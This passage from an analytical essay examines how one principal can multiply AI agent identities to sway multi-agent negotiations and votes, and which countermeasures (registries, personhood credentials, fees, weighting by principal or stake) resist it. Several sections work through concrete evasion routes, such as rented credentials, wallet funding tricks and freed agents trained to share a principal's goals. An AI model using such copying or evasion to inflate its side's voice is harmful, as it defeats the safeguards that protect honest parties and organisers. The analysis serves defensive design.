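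*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out that an entry in a registry open to anyone means little if it costs little to create. On Ethereum, 48% of the agents were registered in batches, with up to 182 in a single transaction. Only 3% of Ethereum's registered agents had both a valid description file and a declared service, compared with 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base.

Ownership records can mislead in either direction. The top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. The lower figure may not mean that BNB Smart Chain is closer to one agent per party, because one person can open hundreds of wallets. *Web3 x AI Agents* finds signs that some operators register many agents from one wallet and that others use many wallets for one agent, probably to collect free tokens that projects hand out to each address. A limit on agents per wallet would stop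 only the operators who use one wallet.

Grouping agents by whoever registered them could also merge separate parties. One account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. The registry cannot show whether those addresses belong to thousands of customers or to far fewer people with several addresses each.

ERC-8004 forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by sending money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there. The study therefore traced which account had first funded each reviewer's wallet. It flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups. This is useful evidence for an investigator, but using it to take away votes would be risky, because two strangers might have received their first funds from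 the same business. A careful operator could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source.

Other Ethereum standards add more checks. According to Xia and colleagues, ERC-8126 gives an agent a risk score from 0 to 100 after several kinds of verification. Low risk scores would not show that two agents have different principals, since all of A's copies could be safe to deal with. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

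### One credential per person

Proof of personhood tries to give each person exactly one account. Some versions rely on the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. Encointer, for example, asks participants to meet in small groups at randomly chosen locations, all at the same time. World ID scans each person's iris and compares the scan with earlier registrations. Idena gives everyone the same two-minute window to solve puzzles that are supposed to be too hard for software.

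These methods meet Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, or avoid it by measuring something that people cannot duplicate. People also differ much less than computers in how many places they can be at once or how many puzzles they can solve in two minutes. An AI agent has no such limits. If a model can solve Idena's puzzles, A can run a hundred instances of it in the same two minutes, so the test works only while software cannot solve the puzzles.

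In 2024, Adler and co-authors proposed personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person at most one credential. The holder could then use a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could link the pseudonyms. The proposal describes what such credentials should do and doesn't test a finished system, but unlike the agent schemes, it addresses uniqueness directly.

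The organisers of a vote among agents could accept one vote per credential. A person running ten agents would then still have only one vote. But a company with 500 employees could ask each of them to lend a credential to one of its agents. The organisers would correctly identify 500 different people, but they would count 500 votes for one principal. An independent AI system with interests of its own would have no credential, so it could not vote.

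| Scheme | What a valid check establishes | Evidence | Does it show that AI voters have different principals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credentials (2024) | The holder is a person to whom the issuer gave only one credential | A proposal | Only if each principal is a person and nobody lends a credential |
| ERC-8004 (2026) | An account controls a registered agent | Measurements of about 173,000 registrations | No |
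| *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) | The agent holds the registered key and has its owner's permission | Proofs and a worked example | No |

### Fees

Organisers who cannot verify principals can still make extra identities less attractive. The simplest way is to charge for each identity, but the fee would have to be high. In the earlier majority-rule example, three extra identities raise A's share from 0.200 to 0.886, so each identity would have to cost more than 0.229 of the pie to make adding them unprofitable. An honest principal would then pay more for its only identity than the 0.200 it could expect from the talks.

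Under unanimity, the fee of 0.133 that prevents a race to copy is enough, but it leaves each honest principal with only 0.067. Making the first identity free would spare honest principals the fee, but the organisers would have to know which identity was each principal's first, and they charge the fee because they don't know that.

The parties also cannot offset the fees by adding them to the pie without losing the deterrent. Suppose each of N identities pays f and the parties divide the enlarged pie by headcount. The pie grows from 1 to 1 + Nf, so each identity receives 1/N + f. Everyone recovers exactly what they paid, including A for all its copies.

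For A, a refundable deposit costs little unless the organisers can confiscate it, and they need evidence of copying to do so. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends a similar stake for ratings, which a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the rating. At present, submitting a rating costs far too little to deter anyone. The median cost on Base was $0.0027, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times as much.

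### Caps and closing dates

A cap on identities per principal would require the same missing information. Organisers could instead limit how many newcomers they admit each day, whoever they are. This slows A down, but if ten places a day go to whoever applies first, A's script can take them all every morning. Genuine newcomers would then wait longer because of a rule meant to protect them. Banning batch registrations would also achieve little, since one address on BNB Smart Chain obtained 3,200 identities through single registrations.

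A closing date for registration stops A from registering a second agent after B has made an offer, as in the earlier example of a deal that failed by one vote. It also lets the organisers test all the identities at once, so A cannot use the same machine for one test after another. A can still add copies before the deadline, so the date works best if it falls before anyone knows what the talks will decide.

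Even an early closing date would not stop an operator who keeps identities in reserve. Many registered agents are little more than reserved names, and on Ethereum 53% had never been given a link to a description file. So far, few of these empty entries have later become active, but an operator could prepare some for this purpose. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so A could buy old ones after the closing date. To prevent this, the organisers would have to require that the same account had held each identity since that date, but A could get around the rule by buying the whole account.

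### A low starting weight

Organisers could give each newcomer a low starting weight, as *Deliberative Curation* does, instead of limiting the number of newcomers. But if A adds m new identities, it still gains m times that weight, with no upper limit.

Suppose that each of the five established principals has a weight of 1, each newcomer has a weight of 0.05, and an offer needs more than half of the total weight. A needs three more units of weight to match its four rivals and gain a veto. That takes 60 copies (60 × 0.05 = 3), compared with three under a headcount rule. If each identity costs 0.001 of the pie, the 60 copies cost 0.06. If A's chance of proposing also follows weight, its share rises by the same 0.686 as before. The low starting weight makes the attack twenty times as expensive, but A still makes a net gain of 0.626 of the pie.

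The organisers could lower the weight further. At 0.004, A would need 750 new identities, which would cost 0.75 of the pie, more than the 0.686 that A would gain. A small fee combined with a low weight can therefore deter copying when neither would do so alone, and the fee costs the established parties little. But a genuine sixth principal would enter with only 1/250 of a vote. If an identity costs a hundredth as much to create, the weight must be about a hundredth as large to have the same effect.

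A's copies may also be able to do the work that earns newcomers more weight. Once three of them reach full weight, A has its veto. *Deliberative Curation* describes the waiting period as a weak barrier against a patient attacker. It recommends adding registration costs for operators, limits on how fast they can create identities, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. Its simulations used a fixed population of 100 agents, so they did not test what happens when thousands of newcomers arrive.

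### How verification can fail

A trusted agency that gave each principal only one credential could make most of these measures unnecessary. But A can pay other people for the use of theirs. A rented credential passes every check because it is genuine, and its owner may have no interest in the talks beyond the rent. A check on personhood would have done little in the PCCW vote, for example, because the 494 insurance lots that supported the takeover went to real people, each of whom could have proved that they were human and had not voted before.

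Shell organisations work in much the same way. If the agency certifies companies, A can set up three with different names and directors. All three certificates will be correct, although the companies serve one owner.

The agency itself may also fail. An employee might sell credentials, or someone might steal the agency's signing key and produce as many credentials as they like. Using several agencies reduces dependence on any one of them, but unless they compare records, a person can get a credential from each. With three agencies, A could have three votes while rivals who applied only once have one each.

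Even an honest agency makes mistakes, and software can keep applying until one benefits it. Suppose the agency detects 90% of duplicate applications. If it only rejects those, A can expect to gain three extra identities from thirty attempts. If it also bans an applicant after the first duplicate it detects, A's chance of getting three in a row past the check is one in a thousand.

A ban makes it more serious to mistake an honest applicant for a duplicate. If the agency makes this mistake with 1% of honest applicants, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of five honest principals will lose its vote. An appeal could correct the mistake, but it would take time and give A another opportunity to argue for its copies.

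### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer's power

To find duplicates, the agency has to compare people using information that stays the same from one application to the next, such as an iris scan, an identity document or a record of who owns a company. A leak could reveal who took part in confidential talks, and nobody can replace an iris as they would a password. Using a separate pseudonym for each service protects the holder, but makes it harder for organisers to notice that the same person controls parties in several related negotiations.

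*Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns that an identity scheme that publishes an agent's response times and refusals might help competitors work out its strategy. The paper suggests that future systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that it meets a requirement without revealing the underlying data. Such a proof could also hide a principal's name while showing that the principal holds a valid credential, but it could not fix the error if an agency had issued the same principal two credentials.

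Strict verification also keeps some legitimate parties out. People may lack documents, live far from a scanning device or refuse to give biometric data to a private company. Small organisations may find the paperwork harder than large ones, even though large ones are better able to set up shell organisations.

Whoever issues credentials can also change the result by withdrawing one. Suppose A has got three identities into the talks and its four rivals have one each. Under simple majority, the rivals can still pass an offer without A. If the issuer revokes the credential of one rival, E, just before the vote, the remaining three can no longer form a majority on their own, and A's expected share rises from 0.429 to 0.875 without A adding another copy. Organisers could prevent this by freezing the list of credentials once talks begin, but then they could not remove a copy they discovered during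 the talks.

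## Counting principals instead of agents

Suppose an honest agency has told the organisers which agents belong to which principal. The organisers can then let A run as many agents as it likes and give them one unit of weight in total, the same as B, C, D and E each have. Whenever A adds an agent, the weights of its existing agents shrink so that the total stays at one. The rule turns copying into splitting without needing a cap or a fee.

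### One unit of weight, however many agents

The weighted Nash solution chooses the division that maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^wₙ,

where x is a party's share, d its disagreement payoff and w its weight. Moving a sliver of pie from one party to another raises this product as long as the receiver has more weight per unit of gain than the giver. At the maximum that ratio is the same for everyone, so the parties' gains are proportional to their weights.

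Under a headcount rule, every identity has a weight of 1, and A gets k/(k + 4) of the pie. If each of A's k copies instead has a weight of 1/k, the weights add up to 5 for any k, so each copy gets 1/(5k) of the pie and A gets 1/5. If the copies act as a bloc with a total of x, A contributes k factors of x^(1/k) to the product. These multiply to x, the same as for a single agent.

The organisers must also count A's fallback only once. Suppose each of the five principals could get 0.10 without a deal. The surplus is then 0.50, and splitting it equally gives everyone 0.20 in total. If A has three copies and the organisers credit each copy with a fallback of 0.10, the surplus appears to be only 0.30. A then gets 0.30 plus a fifth of 0.30, or 0.36, although its weight has not changed.

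In random-proposer models, each party's chance of proposing can serve as its bargaining weight. Anbarci and Sun's *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2012) reviews several such models in which the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution as the risk of breakdown becomes small. Choosing the proposer by drawing a principal first and then one of its agents therefore has the same effect as dividing the principal's weight among its agents.

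Majority voting needs more care, because an offer can pass with only some of a principal's fractional votes. If A's three agents have a third of a vote each and an offer needs more than 2.5 of the five votes, two rivals can pass one with the support of only two of A's agents, since 2 + 2/3 is enough. If the three agents vote independently, their combined power on the Shapley–Shubik index is 0.257, compared with 0.200 for a single agent with a whole vote. The organisers can avoid this by giving A one indivisible vote and letting A decide how to cast it.

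### Splitting types and replicating players

The same arithmetic arises when a bargaining solution has to account for uncertainty. In *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, Harsanyi and Selten (1972) study two bargainers who don't know everything about each other. Each player has several possible types, each with a known probability. A seller, for example, might be patient or in a hurry. The solution maximises a product with one factor for every type.

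*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of cooperation among agents that cannot communicate, sets out the axioms behind this solution. One of them covers splitting a type in two. For example, the patient seller, who has probability p, can be split into patient sellers with a red logo and patient sellers with a blue one. If a fraction ν of them have the red logo, the new types have probabilities νp and (1 − ν)p. The logo affects nobody's payoff, so the axiom requires that both new types get what the patient seller got before and that nothing else changes.

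Together with the other axioms, this makes each type's probability its exponent in the product. If g is the patient seller's gain, splitting the type leaves the product as it was, because

g^(νp) × g^((1 − ν)p) = g^p.

Without these exponents, a longer description would get a player a larger share. Suppose A and B divide a pie, and B's logo is equally likely to be red or blue. If B gets y whatever its logo, the weighted product is (1 − y) × y^½ × y^½, which peaks when each side has half. If both types counted in full, the product would be (1 − y)y², and B would get 2/3. B would get the same share under a headcount rule by sending two agents against A's one.

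B's types differ from A's copies in one respect: only one of the types actually exists, so both can have the same payoff without dividing the pie further. A's copies all exist at once, so they have to share what A gets. This doesn't matter if the copies act as a bloc, but if they want slices of their own, each will get less as their number grows.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, keeps all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, which requires equal treatment of players in identical positions. The unequal solutions this allows are exactly those that the ordinary Nash solution produces when the players are replicated. If three negotiators want what A wants and two want what B wants, the Nash product is x³y², and A gets 3/5. With one negotiator each, weights of 3/5 and 2/5 give the same division.

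Weight and headcount are therefore interchangeable in the formula, so dividing a principal's weight by the number of its copies exactly cancels the copies' effect. For the same reason, the formula treats a party that has earned a weight of 3, perhaps through its holdings, the same as one that has simply brought three agents.

The axioms don't determine each party's weight. Anbarci and Sun observe that Harsanyi and Selten, and later Kalai, characterised the whole family of weighted solutions without singling one out. They add a condition that each of two parties must get at least what it could expect from a lottery in which the winner takes everything, so the odds of the lottery determine the weights. Somebody still has to decide who gets a ticket. Extended to five principals with one ticket each, the condition guarantees everyone 1/5, which uses up the whole pie. With one ticket per identity,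 it would guarantee A's three agents 3/7 together.

### Companies and their owners

Suppose A is a company that negotiates through three wholly owned subsidiaries, each with its own agent. If the organisers count the subsidiaries as principals, A's group gets 3/7 again. It seems clear that the organisers should count the group once, as Chae and Heidhues do with a coalition, because all the profits go to the same owners.

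Principals are harder to count when ownership is partial. The organisers might treat a company as part of A only if A owns more than half of it. A could then set up ten affiliates, keep 49% of each and sell the rest to outside investors. There would be 15 principals with 1/15 of the pie each. A would collect its own 1/15 and 49% of the ten affiliates' shares, or 0.393 in total. The investors would get 0.340 between them, and each rival's share would fall from 0.200 to 0.067.

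A lower threshold may not stop A from gaining, because investors will pay in advance for what an affiliate is going to receive. If they pay full value for their part of the ten affiliates, A ends up with the equivalent of 11/15 of the pie, whatever percentage it keeps. Without these payments, A would gain nothing from new affiliates if it could own no more than a fifth of a separate principal, since each one would shrink A's own slice by at least as much as A received from it.

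Each affiliate in this example has outside owners who really want a larger share for it, so a test of whose interests an agent serves would admit all the affiliates as principals. To protect the rivals, the organisers would need to fix the list of principals in advance and make any company that comes out of A share A's unit of weight. This would extend the rule for copies to principals.

Such a rule would disadvantage honest companies. A division that became truly independent after the closing date would have no weight of its own. Counting each owner once also penalises mergers, as in the joint-bargaining paradox, so B and C would have a reason to combine their businesses but keep two registrations.

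### An agent with many principals, or none

Counting principals can also raise an agent's weight. If one agent negotiates for both B and C, it should carry two units; otherwise B and C would lose by sharing an agent. But suppose A's agent acts for a purchasing cooperative with 500 members. If each member counts as a principal, the agent carries 500 units against the rivals' four and gets 99% of the pie.

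A company with 500 shareholders could make the same claim, and it could easily add names to its list of shareholders. The organisers could avoid this by counting organisations instead of people. The choice matters only when the agents represent groups of different sizes. If A represents 500 people and each of its four rivals represents one, counting organisations gives each of A's members 0.0004 of the pie and B 0.2, while counting people gives every person about 0.002. The definition of a principal does not settle which to count, because the agent serves both the cooperative and its members.

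Some agents may act for nobody. Suppose a company closes but leaves an agent running, with money to pay for its own computing. Nobody instructs it or receives what it wins. If such an agent has interests of its own, giving it no weight leaves those interests out of the bargain. If it gets a full unit, A could get around the rule in another way, by training three agents to want what A wants and then setting them free. They would be formally independent, but A's side would have four of the eight votes and therefore a veto.

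A could not order these agents to vote for it, but they might do so anyway. The organisers would have to ask where each agent's goals came from, as well as who owns and controls it. But finding that A shaped their goals would not justify ignoring all of these agents, since parents and teachers shape people's goals too.

### When the copies matter for their own sake

A copy that only wants to increase A's total loses nothing by sharing a unit, but a copy whose own life can go well or badly may lose something. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider software with conscious experiences, desires and interests that matter in their own right. Such minds might soon outnumber people. If they did, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and the system of property, and an equal basic income for every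 mind would fall below what a human needs to survive.

Shulman and Bostrom look for an answer by imagining that humans could multiply as easily as AIs can. If pouring garden waste into a machine produced a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit its use. They might issue permits by quota, or require parents to post a bond covering the child's needs. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would presumably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, the creator might have to share one vote with the copies.

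The argument is that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. It does not assume that machines matter less. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

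Bostrom and Shulman's later list of tentative proposals, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), adds that equal moral status need not bring equal political power. For example, the law might give less power to illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive for making them. Closely related instances might also share rights and responsibilities. People already answer for what they did decades ago, and two fresh copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self.

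Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, which makes a shared vote harder to accept. On that view, a decision that makes a hundred copies suffer is a hundred times as bad as one that makes a single copy suffer, yet the hundred would have no more say in it than a single copy would. Organisers could guarantee each copy decent treatment while giving the whole group one vote, but groups without votes have often found such guarantees unreliable.

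### How many votes for a family of copies?

Giving every copy a vote lets whoever can pay for enough copies decide an election, though it respects the copies' equality and spares officials from tracing who came from whom. In a town with 10,000 voters, one resident who makes 10,000 copies can outvote everyone else. This requires no fraud, since each copy may sincerely hold the opinion it votes for. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

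Dividing one vote among the whole family removes this incentive. If new copies start with their creator's views, the balance of power changes only when somebody changes their mind. The strongest objection is that the fractions are permanent. After ten rounds of doubling, 1,024 individuals have less than a thousandth of a vote each, even if they have lived apart for thirty years and now disagree about everything. Identical twins begin as one embryo and have a full vote each, so it is hard to explain why separate histories should count for twins but not for copies.

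If copies share the vote of the mind they were copied from, an agent can also steal votes by copying another agent. Suppose A steals B's code and runs 99 copies that obey A. B then keeps a hundredth of its vote, and A controls 1.99 of the five votes. The rule would therefore have to exclude copies that B did not authorise.

Limits on reproduction would preserve the rule of one vote per individual. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such limits would violate reproductive liberty if governments imposed them on people today. The limits would also be hard to enforce, since someone would have to know what is running on every sufficiently powerful computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a private machine, report only whether it had found a crime and then erase its memories of the search. Even perfect inspection would not settle what to do with an existing illegal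 copy. Giving the copy a vote would reward the person who made it, but refusing would create a class of voteless individuals who have done nothing wrong.

A fourth possibility is to let copies earn votes as they become different from one another, much as children get a vote when they grow up. This requires a measure of difference that an operator can't manipulate, which is hard to find. A could give its copies different hobbies and memories without changing their views on the pie. If officials measured political views instead, copies would have to disagree with their creator to qualify for a full vote.

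Waiting periods are hard to set because digital minds may think thousands of times faster than humans. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week. If the law required 18 calendar years instead, the copy would experience a wait of 18,000 years.

Even a small allowance for divergence adds up over many copies. Suppose each copy after the first adds 0.1 to A's weight, and the parties divide the pie in proportion to weight.

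| Rule | A's share with 3 identities | A's share with 100 identities |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per copy | 0.429 | 0.962 |
| One shared unit | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| A tenth of a unit for each further copy | 0.231 | 0.732 |

### A share that does not depend on votes

The number of votes matters less if some resources can't be reallocated by voting. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. The last option is almost ideal for maximising total well-being. They think it might also be at least 90% as desirable for humans as having everything, because digital minds could create such enormous wealth.

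The five principals are dividing a fixed pie, so a guarantee of 0.01% would be worth very little to them, but they could agree on a larger one. If each principal is guaranteed 0.15 of the pie and the parties divide only the remaining 0.25 by headcount, A gets 0.257 with three identities and 0.390 with a hundred, and its share stays below 0.40 however many identities it adds.

Such a guarantee lasts only as long as the majority cannot repeal it. Shulman and Bostrom consider this the harder part, since humans would have to rely on a promise from minds that outnumber and outpace them. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to keep the arrangement. They are uneasy about this because it means designing voters to consent, which many people would find objectionable if someone did it to human children.

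## Weighting votes by stake

Counting principals works only if someone knows which agents belong to whom. Organisers don't need to know this if they weight parties by stake instead of counting identities. If each of the five principals pledges $1 million and they divide the pie in proportion to the pledges, A gets one fifth. If A splits its million equally among three identities, each gets one fifteenth, so A still gets one fifth in total. The organisers only have to check that the money exists and that nobody pledges the same dollar twice.

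### Why the shares must be proportional

Many other rules also give larger stakes larger shares, but they reward either splitting or merging. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) study the payments that blockchains such as Bitcoin make to miners for contributing computing power. They prove that proportional division is the only rule that treats equal stakes equally, pays out the whole reward, and gives nobody a reason to split a stake or to pool stakes and share the proceeds.

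Suppose A has a stake of 3 and each of its four rivals has a stake of 1. If A split into three identities, there would be seven equal stakes, and each would receive 1/7 of the total. A rule that gave A less than 3/7 under one name would encourage it to split. A rule that gave it more would encourage three separate holders of one unit each to merge. Chen and colleagues give an example of each problem. Shares proportional to the square roots of the stakes encourage splitting, and shares proportional to their squares encourage merging.

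| Shares in proportion to | A under one name | A under three names | B and C separately, in total | B and C merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Squares of stakes | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.267 |
| Square roots of stakes | 0.302 | 0.429 | 0.349 | 0.275 |

*A is under one name in the last two columns.*

An organiser who worries only about splitting could weight votes by the squares of the stakes, but that would favour A even more. When A is the only large holder, any rule that meets the other conditions and never rewards splitting must give A at least its proportional 3/7. The organiser therefore cannot give the small holders more than their combined proportional share without giving A a reason to split.

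The same result appeared earlier in the study of bankruptcy, where creditors divide what is left of a firm that cannot pay all its debts. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proves that the proportional rule is the only one under which no creditor gains by splitting a claim and no group gains by merging claims. She does not need to assume equal treatment, because it follows from the other conditions. But the proof requires the rule to work for every possible set of claims and any number of creditors.

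One rule that fails comes from the Talmud. When the firm's assets cover no more than half the total debt, the rule pays every creditor the same amount, except that nobody receives more than half of their claim. De Frutos considers claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 on assets of 400. The creditors receive 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor splits its claim into two claims of 200, each of the two receives 87.5, and the creditor's total rises from 125 to 175. A bank could do this by transferring part of its claim to a subsidiary.

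Later work derives the proportional rule from weaker assumptions. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, show that it is enough to rule out gains from merging two claims or splitting one in two, provided there are at least three potential parties and the rule pays out the whole amount without making anyone pay in. Their result also covers joint ventures that earn more than the partners put in. Calleja et al. (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, rule out only gains from merging and splitting by identical agents. When claims are positive rational numbers, this still leaves only the proportional rule.

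### When votes have to reach a quota

These theorems apply when the rule itself divides the pie. If the parties instead cast weighted votes on proposals, each proposal either reaches the quota or fails, and a party's influence may be far from proportional to its weight. Two power indices measure this influence in different ways.

- **The Shapley–Shubik index**, used earlier, depends on the order in which voters join a coalition.
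- **The Banzhaf index** ignores order. It counts the winning coalitions that would lose if the voter left, and divides this count by the sum of the counts for all voters.

In the earlier example, three voters have a weight of 2 each, and one of them splits into two halves. With a quota of 5, a half completes a winning coalition only if it arrives third and the other half arrives last. That happens in two of the 24 possible orders for each half, so their combined Shapley–Shubik index is 4/24, or 1/6. In the Banzhaf count, each half is essential to one winning coalition and each full-weight voter to three, so the halves' combined index is 2/8, or 1/4.

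| Quota | Power before the split | Shapley–Shubik power after | Banzhaf power after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Whether a split helps can depend on the index. Aziz and colleagues give an example that fits the five principals, in which A has two votes, the others have one each, and an offer needs five of the six. A's Shapley–Shubik index is 2/5, because it completes a winning coalition whenever it arrives fourth or fifth. Its Banzhaf index is 5/17, or 0.294. If A splits into two voters with one vote each, all six voters are alike and A's two together have 1/3 on either index, so the split lowers A's Shapley–Shubik power and raises its Banzhaf power.

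Both indices treat A's two halves as separate players. If the halves always vote together, the other four still cannot reach five votes without them, so A keeps its veto. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) makes a similar distinction between a bloc's influence on decisions, which splitting may not change, and how much the bloc can extract for its votes, which splitting can change. The indices matter most when organisers use them to set payments, or when each identity bargains for its own price.

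### How much a voter can gain by splitting

With n voters, splitting into two identities can multiply a voter's Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, or divide it by as much as (n + 1)/2. Aziz and colleagues prove that both limits can be reached, and changing the quota by one vote can switch the result from one limit to the other. Suppose five principals have two votes each and A splits its pair. If an offer needs all ten votes, A's power rises from 0.200 to 0.333. If it needs nine, A's power falls to 0.067, because the others now need only one of A's two identities.

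Under the Banzhaf index, a two-way split can again at most double a voter's power. Aziz and colleagues prove that the split cannot reduce that power by more than a factor of n, but the largest reduction they found grows only with the square root of n.

These limits do not apply to splits into more than two identities. Under unanimity, a voter's power approaches 1 as it adds identities, just as A's share did when A added copies. In an earlier paper, Aziz and colleagues observe that every voter has the same motive to split, and that if all of them do, they return to parity. This is the same copying race, even though the total weight is fixed.

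A voter may not know whether splitting its weight will help. Aziz and colleagues show that working this out is NP-hard for both indices, even if the voter can only split into two equal parts. The difficulty is that a voter with very little weight may matter only if the others' weights can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and checking this can take a long time when there are many large weights.

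As with false names in joint projects, this difficulty offers little protection in simple negotiations. If votes are whole numbers of moderate size and A can use only a few names, a program can check every split in a reasonable time. When the rivals' weights are too large for that, Aziz and colleagues suggest estimating the index from random samples. A may miss a small gain this way but will probably find a large one.

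A single large voter among voters with one vote each can find a good split without a program. If it divides its weight into single votes, all voters become alike and its power equals its share of the votes. Gafni and colleagues prove that this split always gives the large voter at least half the Shapley–Shubik power it could get from its best split.

When several large voters split at the same time, their combined Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their combined share of the votes, however they split. If they hold 30% of the votes, for example, they can have at most 60% of the power. The Banzhaf index has no such limit.

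The limit protects small voters as a group but not large voters from one another. Suppose three companies have five votes each and an offer needs all fifteen. If only company A divides its votes among five names, with one vote each, it has five of the seven names and its power rises from 1/3 to 5/7. The three companies together have all the power both before and after the split.

The bound also assumes that nobody can split a vote below the size of the smallest voter's holding. Organisers could enforce this with a minimum stake per identity, although a high minimum would keep small parties out.

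Gafni and colleagues conjecture a matching limit on losses, under which no combination of splits can reduce the large voters' combined Shapley–Shubik power by more than half, but they have not proved it. They checked every game with fewer than 25 votes on each side, comparing about 1.25 billion pairs of games before and after splits. In the worst case, the large voters' power fell by a factor of 1.96. An individual voter can lose much more. If two voters have k votes each, the quota is k + 1, and only one of them splits completely, that voter's power drops from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1).

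### What could serve as a stake?

Aziz and colleagues mention time, money and battery power as possible weights. Whichever weight organisers choose, two identities that belong to A must have the same total stake as A would have under one name. Otherwise A will gain by splitting, even with proportional shares.

Money meets this condition, but the parties can still compete to pledge more. Suppose the pie is worth $1 million, capital costs 5% a year and the organisers hold pledges for one week. Pledging $1,000 then costs about $1. If five principals had unlimited credit and divided the pie in proportion to their pledges, the contest formula from the copying race implies that each would pledge $160 million. Together they would spend about $800,000 on financing, or 80% of the pie. Creditors in a bankruptcy avoid this race because their claims already exist when the firm fails. Organisers could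 likewise weight votes by what each party held on a date before anyone knew about the talks.

Computing power might seem a natural choice for AI agents. Chen and colleagues describe measuring it by having everyone work on moderately difficult puzzles and counting the solutions each identity submits, which gives an accurate estimate if there are enough puzzles. A's machines find the same number of solutions whether A submits them under one name or fifty, so A gains nothing by adding names.

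However, a principal with more computing power can also run more copies. If A rents three times as many machines as each rival, it gets 3/7 of the pie, the same share it would get with three agents under a headcount rule. The machines limit how many agents A can run, so weighting by computing power makes copying more expensive but doesn't remove the gain from it.

Weighting by contribution would reward agents for useful work and give no weight to those that only register. It suits a joint project better than a dispute over a fixed pie, where nobody has produced anything to measure. The organisers need a measure that duplicate work cannot inflate. If three of A's copies submit the same analysis, counting reports or hours worked would credit A three times. Counting only the first of several identical reports would not prevent this, because A's copies could easily reword the others.

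The fairest basis for weighting votes may be how much each party stands to gain or lose from the outcome. It is also the easiest to exaggerate, since a party risks nothing by overstating a loss it has not yet suffered. If each of A's three copies reports the same possible loss of $300,000, the organisers will count $900,000 unless they know all three serve one principal. Contracts, debts and property records can support some of these claims, but many real losses cannot be documented this way in advance.

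The organisers could combine several kinds of stake. Ju and colleagues show that agents still can't gain by splitting if the weight of each kind depends only on the total amounts and the size of the pie. Suppose A has 40% of the money and 10% of the computing power. If each kind determines half of the pie, A gets 25% however it divides its holdings.

A rule that weighted each identity by its largest holding would let an agent gain weight by splitting its holdings between identities. Suppose A had 40% of the money and 30% of the computing power, and each identity's weight was the larger of its two percentages. A would have a weight of 40 under one identity, but a total of 70 if it put its money under one identity and its computers under another.

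### When one party holds most of the stake

Proportional division gives a party with 57% of the stake 57% of the pie, but a weighted majority vote can give it everything. Suppose A has four of the seven votes, three rivals have one each, and an offer needs four votes to pass. A can pass anything alone, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 1. Gafni and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that a quota close to half of the votes does not guarantee proportional power. Other researchers have found that such quotas usually work well when the weights are random, but the weights in a negotiation with one dominant party are not random.

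The obvious remedies are to cap each identity's weight or to let weight grow more slowly than stake, but both reward splitting again. If no identity may hold more than 20% of the total vote, a party with 57% can keep its full share by dividing its holdings among three identities. Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that countries should have seats at the United Nations in proportion to the square roots of their populations. That rule would be safer among countries, which cannot easily split, than among software agents.

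Holdings may also become more concentrated because people dislike risk. Bitcoin gives the whole reward for each block to one miner, whose chance of winning depends on their computing power. Suppose two miners each have a 10% chance of winning a reward of 1, and value any amount of money at its square root. Separately, each has an expected value of 0.1. If they pool their power and share any reward equally, each has a 20% chance of getting half the reward, which is worth 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.141, so both prefer to merge.

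Chen and colleagues prove that when miners are risk-averse, no rule that gives the whole reward to one winner can prevent both splitting and this kind of merging, except a rule that never pays anyone. In September 2019, the largest mining pool had about 20% of Bitcoin's computing power. Dividing each reward among all the miners would remove the need to join a pool to reduce risk. For the same reason, organisers who weight votes by stake should divide the pie rather than hold a lottery for it.

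### Bought and borrowed stakes

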